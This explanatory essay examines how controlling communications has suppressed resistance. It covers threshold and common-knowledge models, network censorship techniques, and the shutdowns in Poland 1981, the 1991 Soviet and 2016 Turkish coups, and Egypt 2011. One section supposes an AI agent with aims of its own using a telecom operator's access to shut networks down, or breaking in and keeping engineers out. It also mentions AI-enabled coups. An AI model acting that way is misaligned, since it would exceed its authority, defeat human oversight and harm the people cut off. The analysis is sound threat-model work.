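# Could AI-controlled systems suppress resistance by controlling communications and infrastructure?

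## How resistance depends on communication and who controls the networks

Organised resistance is coordinated action against those in power, from strikes and demonstrations to armed revolt. Participants have to find one another, agree on a time and place, and judge whether enough others will turn up. Much of this now happens over telephone and internet networks owned by companies and state bodies that a government can usually give orders to. For decades, rulers and coup leaders have tried to exploit this dependence by occupying telephone exchanges, taking over broadcasters and, more recently, ordering shutdowns, which are deliberate cuts of internet or telephone service for a place or population.

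Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might let a ruler control communications more completely to suppress resistance, or let an AI system do so for its own ends. No AI system has yet suppressed a resistance movement this way, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from human attempts to control communications, the AI that censors and police forces already use, intrusions into real networks, and researchers' hypothetical scenarios.

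### Information and common knowledge

Protesters communicate partly to share basic information, such as where and when a march starts and whether the police are using live rounds. A single message from a trusted friend can contain all of it.

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) treats an antigovernment protest as a coordination problem because each person wants to take part only if the crowd is big enough to make arrest and repression unlikely. Hearing the call to protest is therefore not enough. Each person must also know that the others heard it, know that the others know this, and so on. Theorists call this common knowledge.

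Chwe gives the example of two colleagues separated on a packed bus. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would go, but only with the other. Even if both hear the invitation, it fails if one of them can't tell whether the other heard it, because he then stays on the bus.

Chwe argues that people rarely need to reason through layers of "she knows that he knows that she knows", because experience has taught them which situations produce common knowledge. Hardly anyone can follow such reasoning past two or three layers, but two people who make eye contact don't work through any. The same is presumably true of people standing together in a full square.

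The distinction affects what a ruler has to suppress. Ten thousand private messages and one broadcast can carry the same information, but only the broadcast lets each listener know that the others are listening. Chwe notes that censorship typically restricts public communication most heavily. One of his examples is slavery in the United States, where slaveholding society forbade gatherings of five or more slaves without a white observer.

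Governments seem to use internet shutdowns to stop people from acting together. Global Voices (2026) points to Algeria, whose government cuts the national internet every year during school-leaving exams so that candidates can't circulate the papers. There is no opinion to silence in that case, and the article argues that a shutdown during a protest is also meant to prevent coordination. This explanation is probably too narrow, because an Amnesty International adviser in Broadband Breakfast's *Internet Shutdowns Becoming Routine for Authoritarian Regimes, Panel Says* (2026) also lists hiding events from outsiders and controlling the story told about them.

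People can build common knowledge without a telephone network. Chwe (1996) modelled a group whose members learn through their friendships how willing the others are to act, and found that cliques, where everybody knows everybody, form the common knowledge that collective action needs. When the internet is shut off, workmates or neighbours still have this common knowledge among themselves, but they can no longer learn how willing other cliques are to act.

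### The threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) is the usual starting point for judging how much it matters when people lose sight of what others are doing. A person's threshold is the share of the group that he or she would have to see join before joining too. At that point, the benefits of taking part begin to outweigh the drawbacks. For a rioter, the drawbacks shrink as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person.

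Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one needs to see a single rioter, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which sets off the second, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone who needs to see two rioters replaces the person who needs to see one, the crowd is almost the same, but only the first person riots.

In symbols, let r(t) be the share taking part at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

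r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and growth stops where F(r) = r.

To illustrate what a shutdown could do in this model, suppose 10% of people in a hypothetical city will protest whatever anyone else does, and the thresholds of the other 90% are spread evenly between 0 and 80% participation. Then F(x) = 0.10 + 0.90 × (x / 0.80) until x reaches 0.80, when everyone protests.

If everyone can see all the participants, the first 10% bring out the people with thresholds of 10% or lower, which raises the total to 21% of the city. The total rises to 34%, 48%, 64% and 82% in the next rounds, and then the whole city joins.

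If people can see only half of those taking part, they see r/2 when the true share is r. Participation then settles where r = 0.10 + 0.90 × (r/2) / 0.80, which is about 23%, even though nobody in the city likes the government any better than before.

If people see at least 80% of the participants, everyone still joins, only more slowly. If they see just 70%, participation stalls at about 47%.

A shutdown can also make people angry. Suppose it doubles the share who protest unprompted, to 20%, while the remaining 80% have the same even spread of thresholds. With half the participants still out of sight, r = 0.20 + r/2, and participation stalls at 40%. Anger offsets much of the shutdown's effect, but not all of it. The model doesn't show whether 40% of a city is enough to bring down a government.

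Granovetter's simple model assumes that each person responds equally to everyone else in the crowd, however far apart they are. He also worked through a case where friends count double. In a crowd of 100 where 48 have joined, someone with a threshold of 50% stays out if everyone counts equally. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them have joined, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. A communications shutdown probably hides what distant strangers are doing more than what friends and neighbours are doing, so a model that counts everyone in a city equally may overstate the shutdown's effect.

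Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, note that Granovetter's 1978 article contained no empirical test. They also added a little randomness to his exact thresholds, so that people sometimes join early or fail to join when expected. In their simulations, this made outcomes less sensitive to one missing person, and it could start a protest in a group that seemed to have nobody willing to go first. Randomness helps most when only a small gap in thresholds is holding back participation. The stall at 23% in the invented city is less likely to end this way. If chance pushed participation up to 30%, people would see only 15%, and only about 27% would have reason to take part.

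A field experiment in Hong Kong poses a harder challenge to the threshold model. In *Protests as strategic games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked university students before a planned protest whether they meant to go and how many others they expected. The day before the protest, they gave some of the students, chosen at random, truthful information about other students' plans. The threshold model predicts that students who raised their estimate of the turnout would be more likely to go. The researchers consistently found that these students were less likely to go, perhaps because they thought the protest needed them less.

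If that held everywhere, hiding participants could even raise turnout. But the finding may not generalize, because the subjects were students in one city deciding about one protest, and they received their information individually rather than as the common knowledge Chwe describes. Still, the result suggests that the threshold model is one mechanism among several rather than a law. It is likely strongest where a small crowd is in real danger.

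### One message, from phone to phone

Suppose a student sends "bridge, six o'clock" to a friend across town, using a messaging app whose servers are abroad. Several parties can block the message, and some of them can read it.

Anyone who controls a phone can read the messages on it. Governments can order people to install censorship software, but *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes this as hard to do on a large scale and easy to get round, unless the software is already on the phone when it is sold. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages end to end by default, so the sender's phone scrambles the text and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. According to *Can the government read my text messages?* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, there is no evidence that governments can break modern encryption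 at scale. However, EFF warns that mobile networks do not encrypt ordinary calls and text messages end to end.

The phone sends the message by radio to a mast. Switching off the mast cuts off every phone that has no other mast in reach. Privacy International's *Phone Monitoring* describes eavesdropping equipment that tunes in to a mast and picks up the signals in both directions. Eavesdroppers can also intercept messages on the link between the mast and the rest of the network. Android Authority (2025) reported that researchers had intercepted T-Mobile customers' calls and texts from satellite links serving remote masts. T-Mobile blamed a supplier's faulty configuration at a limited number of sites, and said it had since encrypted call set-up and text messages between handsets and the core of its network.

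The mast passes the message to the operator, the company or state body that runs the network. The operator is probably the party on the path that matters most to a government, because a government can easily identify the operators on its territory and license, own or threaten them. The operator can disconnect one customer or all of them. It also knows where each phone is, very often to within about a city block, and EFF notes that nobody can hide from this while their phone is on and connected to the network. Outsiders can get this data too. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* describes customers who buy access through legitimate operators and send location requests that look like those of an ordinary telephone company.

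Operators can also use deep packet inspection, which examines the contents and pattern of traffic as it passes. The equipment normally works on a copy so the original keeps moving. It can't read the student's encrypted text, but the start of an encrypted connection often includes the server's name unencrypted, and the size and timing of the data packets provide more clues. The operator can therefore often work out which app is in use and block it or slow it down. Hall and colleagues call deep packet inspection the most powerful way to identify traffic, and one of the most expensive.

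Before the app can send anything, the phone has to look up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) to get its numerical address. An operator can block the service by returning a false address or none. This kind of block is easy to set up but fairly weak, because users can send their queries to a different lookup service. In March 2014 Turkish operators used false lookups to block Twitter, and so many people got round the block that Twitter became more popular. The operators then blocked Twitter's numerical addresses, and eventually hijacked queries to foreign lookup services.

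A message also needs a route to its address. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. When an operator withdraws its announcements, other networks can no longer reach its customers, even if the cables and masts still work. A false announcement sends traffic to the wrong place. In 2008 Pakistan's government wanted YouTube blocked, so Pakistan Telecom announced false routes for the site. The announcements spread abroad, and YouTube traffic from the whole internet headed for Pakistan for many hours. Networks elsewhere can repair a leak of that kind, but Hall and colleagues observe that only local operators and exchange points can correct false routes that stay inside a country.

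The student's message now leaves the country through an international gateway, where national traffic meets the global internet. One or two operators often run the gateway, and whoever controls it can cut or filter everything that crosses the border, as Iran's government has done. Because the server is abroad, the message crosses the gateway twice, and closing the gateway cuts off even two people a few streets apart. Users of a domestic app can carry on because their messages stay inside the country, but a company that answers to the government can watch them.

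The message then reaches the platform, the company that runs the app, which can close either person's account or refuse to deliver the message. It can also search messages for forbidden words or hand them over if it holds them in readable form, which end-to-end encryption prevents. Governments get platforms to cooperate through laws, licences and pressure, though they suffer some political damage for it. The message then travels back through the gateway to the friend's operator, mast and phone, where most of the same controls apply.

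### Cutting, filtering and watching

*A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), written for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, sorts the technical methods into eight kinds, from disabling basic infrastructure to throttling, which slows a connection until it is nearly useless. Grouping a controller's options by their effect on people helps explain how they could suppress resistance.

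Cutting people's connections requires no judgement about who is saying what, and encryption can't prevent it. A virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's traffic inside an encrypted link to a computer elsewhere, is of little use without a connection. But a cut also disrupts shops, banks, hospitals and the government's own supporters, and everyone notices it. Hall and colleagues describe disconnection as a last resort that censors can rarely keep up for long. Governments have been looking for narrower methods, and Broadband Breakfast reports that they now disconnect particular SIM cards, block only text messages, or use allowlists, which admit approved services and block everything else.

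Filtering blocks chosen sites, apps or messages and leaves the rest of the network running. It harms the economy less than a shutdown does, and many people may never notice it. But it is hard to separate unwanted traffic from the rest. China once blocked all of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for three days because of a single collection of files. Throttling, which slows traffic down, falls between a shutdown and filtering, and users can easily mistake it for a bad connection.

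Authorities who monitor a network let messages through but learn who sent and received each one and where both people were, even if they can't read it. In the threshold model, this can matter as much as a blackout. If people expect the police to identify them afterwards, joining seems riskier, so their thresholds rise. In the invented city, doubling everyone's threshold stalls the protest at 23%, just as hiding half the participants does, even though the network still works. However, a ruler who shuts a network down can no longer monitor messages on it.

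Some published counts of internet shutdowns combine total blackouts with partial restrictions. EngageMedia's *What is an internet shutdown?* explains that the #KeepItOn coalition, which campaigns against shutdowns, includes throttling and the blocking of particular platforms in its definition. Global Voices found more than 70 episodes in 32 African countries since 2014, but it counted restrictions and throttling along with full cuts, so possibly few of these were total blackouts.

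### How AI could come to hold the controls

Rulers could use AI while keeping the controls in human hands. Software would sort traffic, choose accounts to block and identify organisers from their contacts and movements, and officials would act on the results. Hall and colleagues cite signs, going back to 2016, that censors already use machine learning to decide what to block. Better AI would mainly let censors apply more judgement, making filtering and surveillance easier relative to simply cutting off communications. In the extreme case, a small group might seize power by relying on AI in place of human supporters, which writers on the subject call an AI-enabled coup.

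Operators might also hand over the controls for ordinary business reasons unrelated to protest. A telephone company might use an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction) to configure its routers, repair faults and answer official requests. Anyone who could give the agent orders could then tell it to shut down the network, and an agent with aims of its own would already have the access to do so.

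An AI system could also break into a network as human hackers do, through stolen passwords or software flaws. It would then not need the operator's consent, at least until the operator's engineers noticed. Engineers who can reach the equipment can unplug it, reinstall its software or route traffic around it, so the AI system would have to keep them out or achieve its goal before they finished.

These routes differ in whose cooperation the controller needs. People currently carry out shutdowns. Global Voices notes that the orders to licensed operators are often unwritten and sometimes unlawful under the country's own rules. An engineer who receives such an order can ask for it in writing, stall, leak it or refuse. Whether an AI agent in the same job would do any of these things depends on how its developer trained it and who can change its instructions.

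## Poland 1981, the Soviet Union 1991 and Turkey 2016: seizing communications in martial law and coups

On the night of 12–13 December 1981, Poland's communist government shut down civilian telephone and telex service across the country and imposed martial law. Factories and offices used telex, a network of teleprinters, to send each other typed messages. The government's target was Solidarity, an independent trade union that had grown out of the strikes of 1980 and had about ten million members.

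The shutdown was nearly total, and surviving interior ministry records show how officials did it. They also arrested thousands of people and sent troops into the streets that night, so it takes some work to separate the effect of cutting off the telephones from the effects of the arrests and troops.

### Switching off a country

Poland's interior ministry started preparing for martial law in the summer of 1980. Komaniecka-Łyp describes the ministry's telephone plan, Operation Azalia ("Azalea"), in *Działalność Wojewódzkich Urzędów Cenzury w okresie stanu wojennego*, a study of the provincial censorship offices. Officials planned to cut public telephone service for only a few hours, while the police detained the people on their internment lists.

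Each group that went into a telecommunications building had a ministry or police officer in command, a military unit to take control, and trusted telecom employees who knew the site. The planners excluded their secret informers among the staff, because taking part would have exposed them.

The groups moved at 11.30 pm on 12 December. They could shut down an exchange by turning off its power, so they had little need to damage anything. They started with the local exchanges, so that people in a town couldn't telephone each other as the arrests began. A general at the ministry later said the job took 15 minutes.

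Komaniecka-Łyp counts 330 sites, 60 of them in Warsaw. The historian Andrzej Paczkowski gives 451, also with 60 in Warsaw, in his chapter *“Night of the General” and Day One* (2021). Both say about 5,000 people, most of them soldiers, carried out the operation. Paczkowski quotes a woman who was on duty in the telegram section of Warsaw's main telecommunications centre. She said soldiers burst in and ordered the staff not to move, and one began turning off switches so wildly that she feared he would blow up the installation.

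That evening, Solidarity's regional offices warned its Warsaw headquarters of unusual troop movements, according to Time's *The government uses force after new defiance by the union*. Then the lines abroad went dead, and at midnight eleven police vans blocked the street outside the headquarters.

The interior ministry kept its own communications, which carried ten times their normal load. Ordinary people could not even call the emergency numbers. They were supposed to reach an ambulance or the fire brigade through police patrols with radios.

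*Azalia* (2025), published by the Institute of National Remembrance, a state body that studies the communist period, quotes a man from Polish Radio who had always imagined that in a coup a soldier with a Kalashnikov would make him read something out. He found instead that "you pull out the plug". But the government also needed a way to address the country, and broadcasting soon resumed. *All the Telephone and Telex Lines are Disconnected* (Pál, 2021) recounts that General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who was prime minister, defence minister and party leader, announced martial law on the air at 6 am. People across the country could hear him, but few could discuss the announcement with anyone beyond walking distance.

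### Why there was no general strike

IPN (2006) reports that the planners had considered a much worse outcome, in which Solidarity called a general strike, crowds attacked party buildings and the government might need troops from its Warsaw Pact allies, but none of this happened.

In Rzeczpospolita's *Ofiary stanu wojennego* (2011), a newspaper supplement by IPN historians, Grzegorz Wołk explains that Solidarity couldn't use its strongest weapon, the strike, because communications were down, nobody knew how many people the police had taken, and the government had put large workplaces under military discipline. About two million people worked under this discipline, which brought harsher penalties for striking. The police interned more than 3,000 people on the first night, including a large majority of Solidarity's national commission, and 9,736 over the whole period of martial law.

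Strikes still broke out at some factories and universities, starting the next day. This fits Chwe's finding about cliques, since workmates didn't need a telephone to talk. Miners at the Piast colliery held an underground protest from 14 to 28 December, according to the title of a book listed in IPN's *13 grudnia 42 rocznica wprowadzenia stanu wojennego w Polsce* (2023). But strikers at one plant could hardly find out whether the next plant was on strike too, and the authorities could deal with them separately. Tanks drove into many workplaces. Police beat strikers and made them sign declarations of loyalty. On 16 December, police opened fire at the Wujek mine, and nine miners died. The next day Zbigniew Bujak, a Solidarity leader in hiding, appealed to workers to stop short of the point where the government would use guns.

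The arrests could have prevented a national strike even if every telephone had worked. In Granovetter's crowd, if the police had removed the one person who would riot alone, nobody else would have rioted. Solidarity's leaders also named a date and a demand that millions of members would recognise, a role the threshold model leaves out.

The suppression also depended heavily on force. Kozłowski (2023) puts the deployment at 80,000 soldiers and more than 60,000 militia and secret police. The 5,000 people who cut the telephones were equal to about 4% of that total, but their share of the effect could have been larger, because the shutdown may have let the army take on its opponents one factory at a time. At a meeting on 8 January, General Zdzisław Sarewicz of the interior ministry credited the shutdown with hindering coordination and delaying the rebuilding of opposition structures underground.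 He was assessing his own side's work, but the evidence supports this modest claim.

Solidarity's underground leaders called a national protest strike for 10 November 1982, after parliament had abolished the union. Few workers joined, although local telephones had been working for ten months and long-distance lines for four. This suggests that fear of losing a job or going to prison could keep people at work without a communications shutdown. The comparison with 1981 is imperfect, because the union was weaker than it had been a year earlier and the police were monitoring calls.

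### Monitored calls and opened letters

The authorities restored service in stages. From 20 December, officials and enterprises with written permission could make calls of up to five minutes from supervised points in government buildings. Local telephones in the big cities came back after 10 January 1982. Komaniecka-Łyp dates the reconnection of long-distance lines to 10 July, but one of the historians in Rzeczpospolita's supplement says they were out only until spring. The authorities cut Gdańsk's telephones again as punishment for a demonstration at the end of January.

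People who picked up the receiver now heard a recording saying the call was being monitored, but Komaniecka-Łyp found that technicians and censors checked only between 1% and 9% of calls. If a conversation turned to a forbidden subject, the rules required telephonists to break in, say so and disconnect the call. In most provinces they reported no such conversations. They cut off a few callers, most often for insulting the telephone staff.

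Provincial security chiefs were unhappy with these results. Several complained that telecom workers couldn't tell when a conversation had become "hostile", and in one province the staff's sympathy for Solidarity was a concern. The chiefs concluded that checking calls at random had produced little information. They thought the recording, which cost almost nothing to run, worked much better because it changed how people talked.

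Checking post took far more labour. In the first year of martial law, the censorship offices handled 551.9 million letters and checked 82.8 million of them, or 15%. Most post went through unopened because there weren't enough people to read it; a provincial censor checked about 305 letters a day. The offices held back 930,000 items, including 35,400 Solidarity leaflets and publications. The material they checked also helped the security service open 1,926 investigations and recruit 1,333 informers. It led to the identification of 36 illegal organisations, about one for every 2.3 million letters checked.

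### How Solidarity carried on

After the shootings at Wujek, the leaders still at large turned from physical confrontation to rebuilding contacts inside workplaces, helping prisoners' families and printing newspapers. Couriers carried messages between the leaders, often through several hands, so that a captured courier could give away only a few addresses.

In April 1982 four well-known activists who had escaped internment, Bujak, Władysław Frasyniuk, Władysław Hardek and Bogdan Lis, formed a Temporary Coordinating Commission. This gave the underground a recognised national voice again, four months after the shutdown. Activists in Wrocław had money because they had left 80 million złoty with Bishop Henryk Gulbinowicz for safekeeping. The commission also had an office in Brussels to organise help from abroad.

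The experience of people who had published illegally before 1980 helped to revive part of the union press. The most important paper, *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, appeared until 1989. Wołk thinks the underground press mattered perhaps less for its news than as proof that organised resistance existed. That proof came close to creating common knowledge, where everyone knows that everyone else knows, although someone reading a smuggled newspaper at home can't see the other readers.

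Other tactics made supporters visible to one another without the need for telephones. The underground leaders asked people to turn off their lights on the 13th of each month and put a candle in the window, or to go for a walk while the state television news was on. Some people pinned an electrical resistor to their clothes. Foreign radio, especially Radio Free Europe, broke the state's monopoly on news.

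The underground could not turn this into a quick victory. Wołk writes that only a small part of society was willing to take personal risks such as joining a strike or demonstration. On 31 August 1982, when crowds marked the second anniversary of the agreements that had legalised Solidarity, three people died in Lubin and one each in Wrocław and Gdańsk. The government stayed in power for another seven years.

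By 1988 the economy was failing, new strikes had begun and the government could no longer rely on Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union to protect communist rule. The government then opened talks with Solidarity, which won a partly free election in June 1989. The underground press and the coordinating commission help explain why there was still a movement to negotiate with, though they didn't cause the conditions that led to the talks.

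### Coups as coordination among soldiers

Jaruzelski already commanded the army when he imposed martial law, but people who attempt a coup usually command only part of theirs and need the rest to join them or stay in barracks. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed coup participants in Ghana and compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that this makes a coup a problem of coordination among soldiers. Most officers want to avoid both a civil war and being on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

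A worked example with invented numbers shows why guesses can outweigh preferences. Suppose an officer prefers the government. He values being on its side at 10 if it wins, being on the plotters' side at 8 if they win, and being on the losing side at −20 in either case. Let p be his estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. Then

value of joining = 8p − 20(1 − p)

value of staying loyal = 10(1 − p) − 20p

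and he joins once p is above about 52%. If he dislikes the plotters much more, and values winning with them at only 2, the figure rises to just 58%. Because losing is so costly, a large change in what he wants makes little difference to what he does.

Plotters can exploit this by making the coup look as though it has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact". A broadcast on the main national station helps because it creates common knowledge among officers. Holding the station is also evidence of success, since a government in control would presumably have kept the plotters out. The most important audience for a coup broadcast is therefore the military rather than the public. Officers staging a coup from the very top can also use meetings and the chain of command, while those lower down depend more on the broadcast.

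If Singh is right, a broadcast should fail when soldiers have good reason to doubt it. A rival announcement can give them one.

### Moscow, August 1991

The men who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. On 18 August they cut off the telephones at the Crimean villa where Gorbachev was on holiday. The next morning state television and radio announced that an emergency committee had taken over, and tanks entered Moscow.

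But the plotters didn't arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside and read a statement that called the takeover illegal. The plotters also left Moscow's telephones working. Yeltsin's staff phoned military commanders, regional governments and foreign leaders, and faxed his decrees. Relcom, a new computer network that sent messages between institutes and businesses over ordinary telephone lines, carried the decrees to other Soviet cities and passed news abroad through Finland.

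Relcom's importance is easy to overstate, because few people had access to it and most of what it carried could also travel by telephone or fax. Its users benefited from the plotters' wider failure to control communications. The plotters may have prepared poorly, or believed that television and tanks would be enough.

The plotters controlled the television station, but its coverage still undermined them. Gennady Yanayev, the vice-president who had taken Gorbachev's place, appeared with trembling hands at a televised press conference on the first evening, where a young journalist asked whether the committee understood that it had carried out a coup. The station's journalists then included footage of Yeltsin on the tank and of people building barricades in the main evening news. Their report gave a national audience, including soldiers, evidence that the outcome was still undecided.

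This fits Singh's account well, but the account could perhaps have explained the opposite outcome too. If the coup had succeeded, one could have said that the morning announcement made its success seem certain. A proper test of the theory would require specifying beforehand what makes a broadcast convincing.

Loyalties also explain much of the coup's failure. Some commanders wavered or quietly sided with Yeltsin, and officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit were unwilling to storm a building surrounded by civilians. Three young men died on the second night in a clash with armoured vehicles, and the next morning the defence minister ordered the troops to withdraw. Telephones and television helped the waverers find out about one another, but they were already reluctant. A tighter communications shutdown would have made Yeltsin's work harder and might have left Alpha's officers feeling more alone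 in refusing, but it wouldn't have made them willing to shoot.

### Turkey, July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, a faction of the Turkish armed forces blocked bridges in Istanbul, sent jets over Ankara and took the chief of the general staff hostage after he refused to join them. Soldiers entered the state broadcaster, TRT, and shortly after midnight made a newsreader announce that the armed forces had taken control of the country.

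That might have been enough for a coup in 1970, but in 2016 Turks also had dozens of private channels and a mobile network that the plotters didn't control. The prime minister had already telephoned a private station to say part of the army was attempting an uprising. Within about a quarter of an hour of the TRT announcement, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk, a private channel, by video call on a mobile phone that a presenter held up to the camera. He told people to go to the squares and airports, and large crowds did. Senior commanders went on air to say that the armed forces as a whole weren't behind the coup. The government also sent text messages to the public, and mosques broadcast calls from loudspeakers.

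The plotters then tried to correct their mistake. Soldiers attacked Türksat, the state satellite company, near Ankara, apparently to take the other channels off the air, and two of its employees died. Other soldiers entered CNN Türk's building a few hours after the president's call and interrupted its broadcasts, but by then the public knew he was free. The coup collapsed by morning, after about 250 people had died resisting it.

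Turkey is probably the better test of Singh's theory, because the two broadcasts came so close together and made opposite claims. TRT told soldiers that the matter was settled. Erdoğan's appearance on a telephone screen showed them that it wasn't, because he was alive, free and giving orders, even though the picture was small and he was plainly not in his palace.

The video call's effect is hard to separate from everything else that went wrong for the plotters. They started hours early because they feared the intelligence service had found them out. The commandos they sent to Erdoğan's hotel arrived after he had left. Most of the army never joined, and the police fought for the government. With so few units behind it, the coup might have failed even if the plotters had taken every channel off the air. The call's clearest effect was on civilians, who came out in the middle of the night because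 they heard their president ask them to.

The government relied on open networks during the coup, although it had ordered Twitter blocked in 2014. In the first hours, several social media services were hard to reach, as in earlier emergencies in Turkey. Access improved while the government was still calling its supporters into the streets.

### When officials and technicians refuse

Plotters who seize a capital still need people to run it. In March 1920 a brigade of German soldiers who opposed the new republic marched into Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. The elected government fled. Most of the army was unwilling to defend it, so troops did not stop Kapp at first.

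Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. Trade unions and Social Democrats called a general strike that millions of workers joined. Berlin lost its electricity, trams and most of its newspapers. Kapp could hardly publish his own decrees, and he gave up after about four days. The strike organisers had advantages that Solidarity lacked in December 1981, since most of their leaders were free and the call went out before anyone could stop it.

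The Polish planners had prepared for workers refusing to cooperate. To turn off the exchanges, they needed only a few trusted technicians in each building and soldiers to watch the others. They didn't need the woman in the telegram section to agree, and the soldier at the switches could turn them off without understanding how they worked.

Running a network under surveillance took many more willing people. In the larger provinces for which Komaniecka-Łyp found figures, 3 to 12 security officers monitored telephones, telegrams and telex, alongside 95 to 315 telecom workers who did most of the checking. The telecom workers could do the job badly without openly refusing, and the security chiefs' complaints suggest that some did. Several chiefs wanted security officers to take over the listening next time but didn't have enough of them. AI that can follow a conversation might remove that shortage.

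## Egypt 2011, Bangladesh 2024 and Nepal 2025: restrictions followed by the fall of a government

President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt resigned two weeks after his government cut off the internet during mass protests. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, fled the country 18 days after a nationwide internet shutdown began, also during mass protests. Nepal's prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned amid mass protests five days after his government ordered operators to block 26 online platforms.

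Cases chosen because the government fell cannot show that shutdowns fail. Suppose 100 governments shut down the internet during protests and 4 fall, while another 100 face similar protests, leave the internet on, and 8 fall. The shutdowns would have halved the risk, but someone who looked at just the 4 would see only failures. In August 2020, Belarus cut most internet access for about three days after a disputed election, and President Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power. Egypt, Bangladesh and Nepal are more useful for studying how officials imposed the restrictions, what still got through, and whether the restrictions themselves helped the protesters.

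### Egypt's rehearsals and orders

Egypt's government practised its 2011 communications shutdown twice. Ramadan (2018) reconstructed the preparations in *Isolation.. The cutting of communication during the January 2011 revolution*, written for AFTE, an Egyptian rights group. She drew on court papers and on files that citizens took from the State Security Service when they stormed its offices in March 2011.

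Officials first cut communications on 6 April 2008, during a strike by textile workers in the town of Mahalla. They did it through a committee called the "emergency room", which met at the Ramses telephone exchange in central Cairo. Its members came from several ministries, the telecoms regulator, the three mobile companies and the internet providers.

The second trial, in October 2010, followed a text message from abroad that falsely reported Mubarak's death. This time the committee practised blocking and slowing particular websites, and cutting mobile service in one area, one province or the whole country. The attempt to slow a website exposed technical gaps, which the companies promised to study.

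On 20 January 2011, less than a week after a popular revolt drove out Tunisia's president, Egyptian ministers met to prepare for demonstrations that activists had called for 25 January. They could use Article 67 of the 2003 telecommunications law, which allows certain state bodies to make companies cut service when national security is in danger. Habib al-Adly, the interior minister, ordered a cut around Tahrir Square in Cairo for 25 January. Two days later he ordered a nationwide internet shutdown from that evening and a one-day cut in mobile service in Greater Cairo and three other provinces from the morning of Friday 28 January.

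### Five days without the internet

Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, tracked the shutdown through the routing announcements that networks abroad use to reach Egypt. At 10 pm Cairo time on 27 January, 2,928 blocks of Egyptian internet addresses were visible. A couple of hundred disappeared over the next two hours, then about 2,500 within 20 minutes just after midnight. By 1.30 am only 176, or 6%, were left.

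After an operator withdraws its routes, its customers may still be able to send traffic, but replies can't reach them. The researchers could see this outgoing traffic because many Egyptian computers had caught Conficker, a worm that scans the internet for new victims, and some kept sending packets to a large range of unused addresses that the University of California San Diego monitors. This was little help to protesters, since nearly everything people do online needs a reply.

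It is less clear who turned the internet off. According to Scientific American, the monitoring company Renesys noticed that five big providers had dropped out about three minutes apart, as if someone were telephoning them in turn. According to a presentation to the US Department of Homeland Security, described by Gizmodo Australia, someone instead caused most of the outage by flipping a breaker at the Ramses exchange, and officials pressed the remaining companies by phone. Dainotti and colleagues warn that little can be inferred with certainty about the order of the decisions from the order in which networks disappeared.

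The two accounts differ in how many people had to cooperate. If each provider had to be telephoned, several companies could have stalled, whereas switching off a breaker required only someone in the right building. Most, if not all, of Egypt's undersea cable circuits ran to the Ramses exchange, which was also the main connection facility of the state-controlled telecoms company, so a private provider's refusal would have been much less of an obstacle.

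One provider, Noor, stayed online for four more days. Its customers included the stock exchange and large banks, and observers guessed that this was why the government had spared it. Noor also served a flat in the Dokki district, where activists and journalists crowded into a room they called the "Twitter Hub" and sent out news from Tahrir Square. Late on 31 January, all 83 of Noor's address blocks disappeared at almost the same time.

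Landlines mostly kept working, though some areas lost them for hours. Activists had started collecting landline numbers before the shutdown, and one asked her brother in South Africa to ring their mother for news and pass it on. These methods were good for getting reports out of the country but much less useful for telling a whole city where to go next. People injured in the street had trouble calling an ambulance.

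On 2 February, operators began announcing their routes again at about 11.30 am. More than 2,500 address blocks were back within half an hour.

### Vodafone's position and the cost

Vodafone, one of Egypt's largest mobile companies, said that the authorities had the legal right to order a suspension and that it was "obliged to comply" (Los Angeles Times, *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service*, 2011). It soon added that the authorities could have closed the network themselves, and that customers would then have waited much longer to get service back (Converge Digest, *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt*, 2011). Vodafone restored voice calls on Saturday morning, a day after cutting them.

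This argument suited Vodafone, but it is believable given how much of Egypt's communications the state controlled. It is less convincing as a full defence, because the mobile companies had been part of the emergency room since 2008 and had years to object to the plan or warn their customers.

The government also made Vodafone broadcast text messages to the public that officials had written, as Satter reported in *Vodafone* (2011). An Associated Press reporter received one on 30 January that called on "honest and loyal men" to confront traitors and criminals. By Ramadan's account, text messaging did not return for customers until 6 February, so the government could text protesters for a week while they had no way to text each other.

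In May 2011, after Mubarak's fall, an administrative court fined him, al-Adly and the former prime minister Ahmed Nazif a total of 540 million Egyptian pounds for the damage the shutdown did to the economy. The judges found that it had protected "the regime and its head" rather than national security, according to Masaar's *Fining the president, prime minister, and minister of interior*. The Supreme Administrative Court cancelled the fine in March 2018, according to Egypt Today's *Cairo court abolish LE 540M fine for Mubarak* (2018). It considered that the shutdown had protected the public interest and national security, so the final ruling gives operators little encouragement to refuse a similar order.

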